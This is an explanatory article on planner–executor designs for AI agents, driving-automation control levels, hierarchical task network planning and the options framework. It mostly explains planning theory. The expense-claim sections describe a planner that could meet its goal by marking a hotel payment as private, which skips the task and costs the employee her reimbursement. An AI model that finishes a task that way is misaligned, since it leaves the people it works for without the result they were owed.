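# Planner–executor separation in AI agents and the levels of control

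## What are planners, executors and levels of control?

Planner–executor separation is a way of building an artificial agent in which one part works out the steps to a goal and another part carries them out. Engineers used the idea in planning software, robots and driverless vehicles long before language models existed, and many agents built on language models now use it too. Levels of control are a related idea, familiar from the study of driving. A car journey involves a few large decisions that last for hours and many small ones that last a fraction of a second, and researchers often treat these as separate layers. How closely the two ideas match is an open question, although a planner seems to make the large decisions and an executor the small ones.

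### Agents, policies and feedback

An agent is a system that receives information about its environment and chooses actions to affect it, in pursuit of a goal. The environment may be a road, a warehouse or a computer desktop. An observation is the information the agent receives at a given moment, such as a camera image, a screenshot or the text that a search engine returns. Observations are usually partial. For example, a screenshot of a web form does not show what is in the inbox behind it. An action is something the agent can do to the environment, such as turning a wheel by two degrees or pressing a key.

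A policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for whatever the agent might observe. If *g* is the goal and *h* is the history of observations and actions so far, the policy is π(*a* | *h*, *g*), the probability that the agent takes action *a* given that history and goal. A language model's policy is encoded in billions of numerical weights and nobody can write it out as rules, but it is a policy in the same sense as a thermostat's, which can be written out in a few lines.

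An agent works in a feedback loop. Each action changes the environment, and the agent observes the change and uses it to choose its next action. A script that clicks the same spot on the screen whether or not the page has loaded has no such loop, so it breaks easily. Feedback can take very different amounts of time to arrive. A driver who drifts towards the kerb sees it at once, but one who chose the wrong motorway may not find out for half an hour.

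### One loop, or a planner and an executor

The simplest kind of language-model agent runs a single loop. At each turn the model reads everything that has happened so far, reasons about it, picks one action and receives the result. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such models use search engines, databases and other software, calls this interleaved reasoning and action. The model may write a plan such as "first I will collect the receipts", but the plan is only more text in its history, and no separate component makes the model follow it.

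The alternative divides the work between a planner and an executor. A planner is the component or function that turns a goal into subgoals or steps. A subgoal is an intermediate result on the way to the goal, such as "all the receipts are in one folder". The planner's output is the plan, which can be a sentence, a numbered list, a program or a series of coordinates. An executor is the component or function that carries out a step by choosing actions in the environment.

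In the notation above, the planner takes *g* and *h* and produces a plan with steps *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. The executor then follows a policy π(*a* | *h*, *s*ᵢ), where the current step *s*ᵢ replaces the goal. An executor may therefore never receive the goal, and one given only "download the hotel invoice" has no way to detect that the hotel stay was a private holiday.

Hu and colleagues call this second arrangement decoupled planning and execution. They take as its starting point a planner–worker version, in which the planner writes out a sequence of subtasks and assigns variables to them, and the worker runs the sequence without replanning after each intermediate observation. This avoids repeated deliberation, which helps most when a task needs a long chain of tool calls, but it also means that a surprise halfway through does not change the plan. Some designs therefore let the planner revise the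 plan when the environment returns something unexpected. The more often it does so, the less the two arrangements differ, and an agent that replans after every action is hard to tell apart from a single loop.

These definitions use the phrase "component or function" because a planner can be a separate model, a conventional program, or the same model that does the executing, called a second time with different instructions.

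### An example: the expense claim

Suppose an employee tells an agent with access to her email, her card statement and the company's expenses website to "submit last month's travel expenses before Friday". This instruction leaves nearly everything open. The table lists the remaining decisions from largest to smallest.

| Decision | What is open | When a mistake would probably show |
|---|---|---|
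| Which claims to make | Whether a midnight taxi home counts as travel; whether a trip that straddled two months belongs in this claim | Days or weeks later, when the finance department objects |
| When to submit | Today, or on Thursday, once a missing hotel invoice has arrived | By Friday |
| How to divide and order the work | One claim for the month or one per trip; receipts first or form first | Within the hour |
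| How to enter each expense | Which category, which exchange rate, which receipt goes with which card payment | Within minutes if the website checks entries, otherwise much later |
| Which control to use next | The "Add expense" button, the date field, the upload box | Within seconds |
| Where to click | The exact point on the screen where the "Add expense" button lies | Almost at once |

Higher-level decisions cover more of the task, last longer, and constrain the decisions below them. What happens at lower levels can also change the decisions above. For example, the agent may discover that the hotel invoice is missing only when it tries to download it, and then have to reconsider when to submit.

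Size in this sense is different from importance. As a pointer movement, clicking "Submit" belongs in the last row, but it commits the employee to a statement about money that she may have to defend. An agent could choose every claim correctly and still do harm with one misplaced click.

A level of control is a layer of decisions with its own scope, time horizon and feedback loop. By this definition, the six rows may make up fewer than six levels. The last two rows, for instance, have almost the same time horizon and get their feedback from the same screenshot, so they could reasonably count as one level. The choice of claims is a better candidate for a separate level because it covers the whole month and gets its feedback from the finance department.

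### The three levels of driving

The best-known set of levels comes from driving. Strategic decisions concern the trip: whether, when and where to go, and by which route. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres in traffic, such as whether to overtake, when to change lanes and how fast to go. Operational decisions are the split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration that keep the car in its lane or avoid a sudden obstacle. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard known as J3016, describes the three levels this way and credits a 1985 chapter by J. A. Michon on models of driver behaviour. It also cautions that the three words may have different meanings in other contexts.

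J3016 defines its central concept, the "dynamic driving task", as all the "real-time" operational and tactical functions needed to drive in road traffic. Of its six subtasks, steering and speed control are operational, while manoeuvre planning and signalling are tactical. The other two, monitoring the surroundings and responding to objects and events, are both, so the two levels overlap even in the standard. The definition excludes strategic functions, such as scheduling the trip and choosing destinations and waypoints, because the standard treats these as the user's decisions, even when navigation software helps. J3016 allows exceptions. In a fleet of driverless taxis, for example, software may also handle timing, route planning and even the choice of destination, for purposes that a human dispatcher or a company sets.

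This wording has spread beyond the standard. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated mobility, repeats the definition and subtask labels. The newest edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new short descriptions of its automation levels but is still based on the dynamic driving task.

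The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines an operational function as a capability to control the vehicle's real-time motion through micro-changes in steering, braking and accelerating, and to react immediately to avoid a crash. A tactical function covers perceiving the surroundings and then planning, deciding on and executing manoeuvres. Because this definition includes execution as well as planning, "tactical" cannot be a synonym for "planner".

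### Modules, levels and autonomy

People tend to conflate three separate questions when they describe agents. One is whether the system is built with a planner module that passes a plan to a separate executor module. An engineer can answer this by reading the code.

Another question is whether the system makes decisions at separate levels. How it is built is only indirect evidence of this. A single model running in a single loop can decide which taxi rides to claim, then the order of the work, then the position of each click. It covers every row of the table with no internal boundary that an engineer could point to. Conversely, a system can have two modules and make nearly all its decisions in one of them. For example, a planner might write "click Add expense, type 84.50, click Save" and pass each line to a grounding model, which turns a described action into a location or command the computer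 accepts. The plan already reaches down to the second-last row, so the grounding model has very little left to decide.

By a system's autonomy, most people mean how much it decides without a person. This depends on how the agent and the people around it share the work, and it can change while the software stays the same. If the company requires the employee to approve every entry, the two-module agent has little autonomy. If the company removes the approval step, the agent has a good deal more, even though its planner, grounding model and plan are unchanged. The single-loop agent, which has no planner, might submit the whole claim without asking anyone. SAE International's J3016 similarly defines automation levels by the roles that the design assigns to the user and the system, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

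Functional definitions like these describe what a system does and who is responsible for it, regardless of how it is built. J3016 lists providing such definitions among its guiding principles. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the standard, also describes its perspective as function-oriented. An architecture-anchored classification would instead sort systems by which modules they have and how these are connected.

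That second approach appeals to anyone who has to classify agents, because they can inspect the modules before the agent has done anything. Behaviour has to be tested across many tasks, and the results may change with each customer's instructions and permissions. A written plan also gives a person a natural place to step in. If the planner makes all the large decisions and records them in the plan, a supervisor who approves plans controls those decisions. The boundary between the modules would then also be a boundary of authority, and an auditor could read the degree of autonomy off a diagram.

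Driving seems to offer a precedent. SAE International describes the driving task as nested loops and relates its automation levels to them. Level 1 automates part of the innermost loop, either steering or speed. Level 2 automates all of that loop, and Levels 3 to 5 automate both inner loops, the operational and the tactical. If each loop corresponded to a module, the number of automated modules would partly indicate the level.

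The precedent is weaker than it looks, however, because the loops represent parts of the driving task, not parts of the software. J3016 labels its picture of them a schematic and expressly not a control diagram. Levels 3, 4 and 5 automate the same two loops. They differ in whether a person must be ready to take over when something fails and whether the system is confined to particular conditions. J3016 also describes a single car that offers adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, and it notes that much of the same hardware and software may deliver all four.

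## How does a hierarchical task network break a task into steps?

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planners break large tasks into smaller ones until only directly executable tasks remain. They can record which larger task each step came from, which makes them a good starting point for studying levels of control. The first, NOAH and NONLIN, date from the 1970s. Most of the precise theory came later, in Erol, Hendler and Nau's *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (1994).

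### Tasks, methods and solutions

A primitive task is an action the executor can carry out directly. It has preconditions, which are facts that must hold beforehand, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. If *s* is the set of facts that hold now, the state after the action is *s* minus the facts it deletes, plus the facts it adds.

A compound task is an activity, such as "travel to New York", that the planner has to break down before it can be carried out. A method describes one way to do this. It pairs the compound task with a task network, a collection of smaller tasks and the constraints on them. A task may have several methods (fly, drive, take the train), and the planner has to choose one.

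The most important constraints concern order. An ordering constraint *t*₁ ≺ *t*₂ means *t*₁ must come before *t*₂. These constraints fix the whole sequence in a totally ordered network, but a partially ordered network leaves some of the order open, so the steps of two tasks may interleave. Erol and colleagues also allow constraints that require a fact to hold before, after or between tasks.

An HTN problem consists of the initial tasks, the initial state, the primitive tasks and the methods. *An Introduction to Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Planning* (Bercher and Höller, 2018) lists three conditions for a solution. The solution must be derived from the initial tasks by applying the methods, contain only primitive tasks, and have an order in which each task's preconditions hold when its turn comes. The problem need not describe a goal state, which suits a task like a round trip to New York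 that ends where it began.

Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning*, reduce the basic procedure to a loop:

1. If every remaining task is primitive, look for an order that satisfies all the constraints. Return it, or report failure.
2. Otherwise, choose a compound task and one of its methods.
3. Replace the task with the method's network. Whatever had to come before the task must now come before all its subtasks, and likewise for whatever had to come after it.
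4. Check for conflicts between tasks, choose a way to resolve them, and go back to the first step.

If a choice cannot lead to a working plan, the planner backtracks to the latest choice that still has an untried alternative and takes that alternative. The conflict checks in the fourth step, known as critics, reduce backtracking by catching problems early. In one example from the paper, a traveller to Las Vegas who spends all her money on a rental car may be unable to see a show.

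### The expense claim as a task network

Suppose the employee's claim covers two card payments, one for a train and one for a hotel. The train company emailed its receipt as an attachment. The hotel's email has no attachment, but the invoice is on the hotel's website. A small HTN with five methods is enough to handle this claim.

| Method | Task it breaks down | When it applies | Subtasks, in order |
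|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Submit the claim | Always | Open the form; process the remaining payments; submit the form |
| Next payment | Process the remaining payments | A payment is outstanding | Get its receipt; enter the expense; process the remaining payments |
| Finished | Process the remaining payments | No payment is outstanding | None |
| Email | Get a receipt | Always | Find the seller's email; save the attachment |
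| Website | Get a receipt | The seller has a website | Log in to the website; download the invoice |

"Email" and "Website" are alternative methods for the same task. "Next payment" is recursive, because its subtasks include the task it breaks down. All the other subtasks are primitive. Saving an attachment requires that one exists. Entering an expense requires the receipt, and afterwards the payment is no longer outstanding. Submitting the form requires that no payment is outstanding.

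The planner starts with the single task "submit the claim" and always works on the first task in its list:

1. It applies "Claim" and adds "open the form" to the plan.
2. The train payment is outstanding, so it applies "Next payment".
3. To get the train receipt it tries "Email". Both steps work, so it adds them to the plan and then adds "enter the train expense".
4. The next task is again "process the remaining payments". The hotel payment is outstanding, so "Next payment" applies a second time.
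5. To get the hotel invoice it tries "Email" again. Finding the email works, but saving the attachment fails because there is none. The planner backtracks, removes "find the hotel's email" from the plan and tries "Website".
6. It adds the login, the download and "enter the hotel expense".
7. No payment is outstanding, so "Finished" applies and adds nothing.
8. It adds "submit the form".

The finished plan has eight actions: open the form, find the train email, save the attachment, enter the train expense, log in to the hotel's website, download the invoice, enter the hotel expense and submit. It leaves out the search for the hotel's email because the planner only simulated that search. Backtracking here takes computing time but doesn't change the inbox. This works only because the initial state recorded that the hotel's email has no attachment. An agent that has to open the email to find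 this out cannot complete the plan before acting.

### Planning in the order of execution

SHOP, the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner, which Dana Nau and colleagues published in 1999, uses this left-to-right procedure. It plans tasks in the order in which the executor will carry them out. By the time it reaches a task, it has simulated all the earlier steps, so it has the complete state at that point.

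Having the current state makes it easy to choose between methods. SHOP can check a precondition by looking it up or by calculating, for example, whether the claim so far exceeds the amount that needs a manager's signature. A planner that expanded "submit the form" first would not yet have the form's list of expenses, so it would have to carry the condition as a constraint and check it later.

SHOP requires totally ordered methods, so it cannot interleave two tasks. Its successor, SHOP2, accepts partial orders and still plans forwards. *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) describes the general technique, called progression. The planner picks a task that has no unfinished predecessor, then applies the task's effects if it is primitive or decomposes it if it is not.

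### Why recursion and interleaving make planning undecidable

Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence, the question of whether an HTN problem has any solution, is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every problem. A systematic search will find a plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does. The result holds even if there are only finitely many states and every method is totally ordered, as long as the initial tasks may interleave.

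This is surprising because ordinary goal-based planning is decidable when the number of states is finite. A plan to reach a goal never has to visit the same state twice, so a program can check every plan that avoids repeats. But an HTN plan may have to pass through the same state many times, with different tasks unfinished each time.

Recursion lets those unfinished tasks pile up. For example, a method for "pack" might consist of opening a box, packing whatever goes inside it, and closing the box. After opening fifty nested boxes, the planner still has fifty to close, and there is no limit to how many it can have. These pending tasks act as an unlimited but restricted memory, called a stack, in which the last box opened must be the first one closed.

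If each task must finish before the next begins, the planner needs only one stack. It can determine whether a plan exists by filling in a finite table that records, for each task and each pair of states, whether the task can lead from the first state to the second. Two recursive tasks that interleave need two stacks, and each task can affect the other by changing a fact the other depends on. Two stacks linked in this way can simulate any computer program, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.

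The proof uses two grammars, which are sets of rules for producing strings of letters. Each grammar becomes a recursive task, and each letter becomes a primitive task. A fact called "turn" forces the two recursive tasks to alternate, so that each time the first adds a letter, the second has to match it. A plan therefore exists only if both grammars can produce the same string, and it was already known that no algorithm can decide this for every pair.

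Hierarchical task network planning becomes decidable if either recursion or interleaving is ruled out. Banning recursion leaves only finitely many ways to decompose the initial tasks, and requiring tasks to be totally ordered prevents interleaving. Planning is also decidable if each network contains at most one compound task, with a fixed place in the order relative to the other tasks.

Decidable problems can still be very hard. Alford and colleagues showed that, for problems without variables, planning with totally ordered methods and unrestricted recursion can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The expense claim belongs to an easier class because its methods are totally ordered and recurse only through the last subtask of "Next payment". If the problem lists each payment by name, the memory a planner needs grows only polynomially. Its list of pending tasks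 never holds more than five, however many payments there are.

### Depth without a fixed number of layers

The HTN formalism does not fix the number of layers in a hierarchy. In the expense claim, the longest chain of decompositions from "submit the claim" down to an action has four steps. With forty payments and the same methods, it would have forty-two, because each payment adds another round of "process the remaining payments". Rewriting the recursive method to split the payments in half each time would make that chain much shorter.

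Depth in the tree is therefore a poor guide to the kind of decision. "Enter the train expense" is two steps below the top and "enter the hotel expense" is three. But both have the same scope and time horizon and get the same feedback from the website, so by definition they are at the same level of control.

Plan length also depends on the specific problem. In *HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration*, Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi (2026) applied an HTN planner to simulated laboratory robots that prepare samples for PCR, a technique for copying DNA. The plan had 55 actions for 4 samples and 611 actions for 96 samples.

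Hierarchical task networks come closest to having fixed layers when there is no recursion. For this case, Erol and colleagues define a level mapping, which numbers the tasks so that primitive tasks get zero and every other task gets a higher number than its subtasks. They give the example of manufacturing, where workers make the components first and then combine them into a product. Such a mapping guarantees that decomposition ends, but the highest number can be any integer up to the number of different tasks in the problem, which depends on who wrote the methods and how finely they divided the work. There is no mathematical reason to have three levels, although a designer could still group the tasks into strategic, tactical and operational ones for other reasons.

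### What the methods rule out

Methods guide the search towards plans that experts know to work, and they also restrict what counts as a plan. Goal-based planning allows any sequence of actions that reaches the goal, whereas HTN planning allows only sequences that the methods can produce. Erol and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to be in New York and has no driver's licence. A goal-based planner might have her take driving lessons, pass the test and drive there. If she finds this unacceptable, she can restrict the driving method to people who already have a licence.

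The same mechanism matters for the expense claim. Suppose the expenses website has a button that marks a payment as private, which also removes it from the outstanding list. A planner whose goal is "claim submitted, nothing outstanding" could press that button for the hotel. Its plan would be shorter than one that fetches the invoice, but the employee would not be reimbursed for the hotel. The HTN planner will never propose this, because no method contains that action. If the hotel's website were down as well, the HTN planner would report that there is no plan.

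This protection depends on the quality of the methods. If whoever wrote them forgot that the employee can phone the hotel for a copy, the methods rule out that step too. Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015) note in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion (Extended Abstract)* that writing a complete set of methods is difficult. They present task insertion, which allows the planner to add actions that no method includes, as a principled remedy.

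Geier and Bercher (2011) proved in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* that task insertion also makes plan existence decidable. Their proof removes recursion from a solution. If a task appears again among its own descendants, the planner can delete the loop between the two appearances and reinsert any actions it still needs. After this, no chain of decompositions is longer than the number of compound tasks. In a problem with |*C*| compound tasks, |*V*| true-or-false facts and at most *b* tasks in any method, the shortest solution has at most *b*^|*C*| × (2^|*V*| + 1) actions. A program can therefore decide whether a plan exists by checking every candidate up to that size.

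Insertion also changes the role of the hierarchy from specifying what must not be in a plan, as in ordinary HTN planning, to specifying what has to be in it, as Geier and Bercher put it. In the expense claim, a planner that can insert actions could mark the hotel payment as private and then apply "Finished". To keep the restriction, a designer would have to forbid that action separately.

### Language-model agents as tasks

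In a classical HTN, the planner has an exact definition of what each primitive task does. Several recent systems use a language model to carry out these tasks, which gives the executor far more discretion. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) uses tasks written in ordinary English, such as "choose a departing flight". A conventional program decomposes the task list, a language model reads and writes files to complete the current task, and another model call checks the result before the program moves on.

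Splitting a task into subtasks helps if the product of the subtasks' success rates is higher than the success rate on the whole task. The researchers expected this to hold because the model sees only the information relevant to its current subtask, so it is less likely to choose a wrong action.

The open model GPT-oss-120b was tested on 43 simplified travel requests. With a task network written by people, it booked a correct outbound flight in 81% of cases, both flights in 61%, and both flights and a hotel in 40%. Without the network, it scored zero on all three. On a block-stacking puzzle, a 20-billion-parameter model with a human-written network beat the 120-billion-parameter model without one. Networks written by another language model also helped, though less consistently.

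Part of this gain comes from a weakness in the comparison, because GPT-oss-120b without a network often kept rereading the same two files until it ran out of steps. Hsiao and colleagues note that adding "have notes on the request" to the goal could reduce this problem in the block puzzle, so some of the benefit may come from a useful hint rather than the hierarchy. The models are also well behind current ones, which may need the network less.

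In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, a paper for a 2026 planning workshop, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues use a goal-based symbolic planner instead of an HTN. The planner chooses a sequence of travel bookings, and a language-model agent carries out each one. They recommend this split because they do not trust language-model agents with long sequences of actions. The agent can fill in details that the plan omits, and the same agent can book flights, taxis and hotels with only a change of input text. The split also spares the planner from representing every airline, departure time and layover, which would make its problem far too large.

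The paper compares the agent's work to refining a compound task in an HTN, with two differences. The planner does not control which steps the agent chooses, and the agent often has to act before it can choose, for example by requesting a list of flights. Some of the decomposition therefore happens during execution, when mistakes have real effects. If the agent books nothing, the system tries again. If the agent books something other than what the plan specified, perhaps because it has the budget and the planner does not, the system keeps the booking and replans the rest. If two bookings clash in time, the system removes the later one and replans. It cannot recover when every available option is over budget. The paper demonstrates that the design can work but reports no success rates.

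Jacopin and colleagues instead keep the language model out of the individual steps. The model passes the goal to a planner descended from SHOP, which fixes the whole sequence of software calls, and an ordinary program then carries them out. This takes two model calls however long the plan is, whereas an agent that chooses each step separately needs one more call than there are steps. An expert can also inspect the plan before it runs. The system completed the same eight-step search of biological databases all three times it was tried. This shows that the connections between its parts work, but a stored plan was bound to produce the same steps each time, and the paper includes no measured comparison with an agent that chooses its own steps.

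In the newest of these systems, the language model writes the decomposition itself. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a planner model breaks a research question into subtasks and records which ones depend on others. The planner waits for the results of earlier subtasks before it breaks down later ones. Each lowest-level subtask goes to a second model, which directs a small team of agents.

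On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, this system answered 89.7% of questions correctly. With the same underlying model, a lead agent that sent out helpers without an explicit hierarchy scored 87.3%, and a single agent in one loop scored 73.9%. Most of the improvement over the single agent therefore didn't require the task network. The network made a bigger difference on PRL-Bench, a set of physics research tasks, where the system scored 46.0 and the lead agent with helpers scored 35.8. In a separate test on 200 BrowseComp questions, breaking everything down at the start lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.5%, or by only three questions.

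Deng and colleagues capped the tree at two levels below the original question to limit its growth and cost. The final trees for correctly answered questions averaged only 1.2 levels. They also dropped the fixed library of approved methods. Their system checks that the proposed subtasks cover the parent task and have no circular dependencies. Given the expense claim, such a planner could invent the subtask "mark the hotel as private", and neither check is designed to detect that this is the wrong way to finish.

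## How does the options framework represent decisions at several time scales?

The options framework describes courses of action that last for different lengths of time, such as pressing a key, opening a door or travelling to another city. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. The task networks in the previous section record which larger task each step serves, but not how long a step takes, how likely it is to work, or whether it is still worth finishing once begun. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) accounted for all three in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* by slightly extending the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning.

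### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and the expected reward for each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

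The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, but later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If *r*₁ is the reward for the next step, *r*₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on, the value of a state is

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal six steps away. The starting state is then worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The exponent is five because the reward for the first step has no discount.

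### The three parts of an option

An option is a course of action with three parts. Its initiation set *I* contains the states in which the agent may start it. Its policy π gives the probability of each action while the option is running. Its termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In Sutton and colleagues' example of opening a door, the option can start only where there is a door, its policy covers reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and it stops once the door is open.

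The termination condition can cover failure as well as success. An option for docking a robot with its charger might stop when the robot has docked or when something has pushed it out of sight of the charger. Designers can also add a time limit, but the option then has to track how long it has been running.

A primitive action, such as moving one cell to the left, is an option that always stops after one step. The agent can therefore use the same equations to compare a single movement with a long journey and choose between them.

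A policy over options, μ, gives the probability of choosing each available option in each state. In the basic scheme, called call-and-return, the agent chooses an option, follows that option's policy until the option terminates, and then chooses again. The policy over options acts as the planner, whose plan specifies only the next option, and that option's policy acts as the executor.

In a related design, the planner hands over a goal instead of a name. In feudal reinforcement learning, a "manager" sets subgoals and a "worker" tries to reach them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that such a system may perform worse than the best single-level policy because each level learns to satisfy its own local goal. Some skills, such as driving in a circle, also have no goal state to aim for. Options avoid both limitations if the set of options is rich enough.

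### Planning in jumps

Under call-and-return, the time between one choice and the next varies, and might be two steps or two hundred. A decision process with this variable timing is called a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues show that any MDP with a fixed set of options becomes one if the agent always runs its options to completion, so they could build on existing theory.

The value of choosing option *o* in state *s*, and then continuing with the policy over options, is

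*Q*(*s*, *o*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹*r*ₖ + γᵏ*V*(*s*′)],

where *k* is the number of steps the option takes and *s*′ is the state in which it stops. The last term discounts everything that comes afterwards by the time the option took. To plan with an option, the agent needs to predict only the reward along the way, where the option will stop, and how long it will take. It can ignore the individual steps.

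Suppose an agent moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 6, where reaching cell 6 gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. One option takes the agent from any of the first four cells to a pillar at cell 4, and another takes it from the pillar to the goal. An agent starting at cell 0 can reach the goal by choosing these two options in turn, the first lasting four steps and the second two.

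The agent can plan by value iteration. It starts with an estimate of zero for every cell, then recalculates all the values in repeated sweeps, using the estimates from the previous sweep. With single steps, the first sweep gives cell 5 a value of 1, the second gives cell 4 a value of 0.9, and so on until the sixth gives the start a value of 0.59. With the two options, the first sweep gives the pillar a value of 0.9, and the second gives the start a value of 0.9⁴ × 0.9, or 0.59, the same value that took six sweeps with single steps.

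Sutton and colleagues ran a larger version of this test in a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. Each movement went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. Every room had two options, each leading to one of its exits. When the goal was in a hallway, two sweeps with these options found the best route from every cell, while two sweeps with single movements left most cells with a value of zero.

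The hallway options could not reach a goal in the middle of a room, so for that case the researchers also let the agent use single movements. Value estimates spread one cell at a time for two sweeps, until they reached a hallway, and then spread room by room. By the fourth sweep, the estimates were close to correct everywhere.

These results show the method under favourable conditions, because the researchers wrote the options by hand to fit the building and supplied exact predictions of their effects. In *Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options* (1998), Precup, Sutton and Singh made the test harder by choosing four destinations at random in an empty grid. Options that led to these destinations still made planning considerably faster. However, options can slow planning, for example when the agent's first estimates are too optimistic. They also cannot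 raise the best achievable value, since an agent can always do at least as well with primitive actions if it has time to work out how.

### When to abandon an option

An agent that must finish every option cannot switch when a better one becomes available partway through. Suppose the corridor has a side door at cell 1, and a third option leads through it to the goal in three steps. The agent cannot choose this option at the start because its initiation set contains only cell 1, which the agent reaches one step into its walk to the pillar. From there, continuing to the pillar and then to the goal would take five more steps, which is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656. Taking the side door is worth 0.9², or 0.81, so the agent should switch. Allowing it to switch raises the value of the start from 0.59 to 0.9³, or 0.729.

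The interruption theorem, which Sutton and colleagues proved, generalises this. If an agent following any policy over options can stop an option early wherever continuing is worth less than choosing again, that is, wherever *Q*(*s*, *o*) < *V*(*s*), the new behaviour is worth at least as much as the old from every state. It is worth strictly more from any state where there is some chance of such an interruption. This holds even if the agent does not take every opportunity to interrupt.

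To see why, suppose the agent may interrupt only its first option and must finish all later ones. When it switches, it exchanges a lower value for a higher one, so it cannot do worse on average. The same reasoning then applies to the second option, the third, and so on.

In one demonstration, an agent crossed an open area using options that each headed straight for one of seven landmarks. When the agent had to complete each option before starting another, its best route took 600 steps. When it could interrupt options, it cut the corners and took 474 steps. The best possible route, using single movements, took 425.

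An agent can therefore plan as though it will keep every commitment, then revise a commitment partway through using values it has already calculated. It compares only the expected future rewards of continuing and switching, so effort already spent is no reason to continue. But the guarantee depends on those values being correct. If a door opens that the agent's model did not include, the agent has to update the values before it can tell whether to switch.

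The theorem also ignores the computation needed to reconsider an option. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that choosing an option can take a lot of computation, for example if a language model has to reason at length. An agent can save computation by reconsidering only every few steps, but it may then persist with a poor choice for longer.

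*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) separates the end of a subtask from the moment when the agent reconsiders its choice, which happen together under call-and-return. The paper uses a small grid world to show that the best policy depends on when the agent will reconsider. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal.

| Policy optimised for | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent chooses again at every step |
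|---|---|---|
| Finishing each subtask | 12 | 11 |
| Choosing again at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the agent reconsider while it follows the first policy saves one step. A policy optimised for constant reconsideration saves three more, but it does worst of all if the agent has to finish each option it starts.

Reconsidering the choice of option at every step raised one simulated walking robot's success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%, but the gains in three other simulated robot tasks were between two and four percentage points. Reconsidering at every step from the beginning of training worked less well in a grid of four rooms, because sticking with an option helps an agent explore. Liu and Jing also show that constant reconsideration can reduce performance in hierarchies with more than two levels. A lower task may have a different reward from the task above it, so a switch that increases the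 expected reward at one level can reduce it at another.

### Options that choose other options

An option's policy can choose other options as well as primitive actions, and the mathematics allows this nesting to any depth. Precup and colleagues compare this to a computer program with subroutines. When an option stops, it returns control to the option that called it. For example, "finish the morning round" could call "deliver the parcel", which could call "cross the corridor", which could call the two walks.

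A hierarchy of options, however deep, assigns a probability to every primitive action at each moment, given what has happened so far. Sutton and colleagues call this rule the flat policy. Any agent built from options therefore behaves identically to some single-level policy, which is of the same general kind as the policy of a single-loop agent.

The flat policy usually needs a memory of which option is running. A robot with its hand just above the table might lower it when picking up a cup and raise it after putting one down. The visible situation is the same in both cases, so the right action depends on the option.

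A flat policy can also take far more space to write down than a hierarchical one. Reward machines, for example, are diagrams of a task's stages and the rewards for completing them. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) proves that every hierarchy of these machines has a flat equivalent, which can be exponentially larger. Learning a hierarchy could take a few seconds in cases where learning its flat equivalent was often infeasible.

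### Why behaviour does not reveal the hierarchy

Although each hierarchy produces one flat policy, many hierarchies can produce the same one. The six-step walk down the corridor could be one option, six single steps, or a four-step option followed by a two-step option. There are five places between steps where one option might end and the next begin, which gives 2⁵, or 32, ways to divide the walk, even without nesting options inside other options, and an observer would see the same six steps in every case.

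Cundy and Filan (2018) faced this problem in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they tried to infer people's goals from their actions. In their example, a taxi driver heads for a landmark either by choosing each turn or by following a habitual route. If a journey includes *m* landmarks and the driver could have used an option to reach each one from *n* other places, there are *n*ᵐ possible sequences of options, or 1,000 for three landmarks and ten places.

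The choice between these explanations can affect what the observer concludes. If someone takes a taxi across the city because it is one of her usual ways of getting around, the observer may infer that she enjoys taxis, when she never considered borrowing a bicycle. Cundy and Filan tried to predict which Wikipedia page players of a navigation game wanted to reach, and found that allowing for hierarchical planning improved their predictions. Assuming a hierarchy can therefore be useful for prediction even when the data also fit other explanations.

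More data can help if the observer already knows a good deal. Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, proved that an algorithm can approximately recover an expert's options from a long enough record of states and actions. But they assumed that the expert used options, that the general form of the policies was known, and that several technical conditions held. Because they assumed a hierarchy of a known type, their result shows how to estimate one but cannot establish that it exists.

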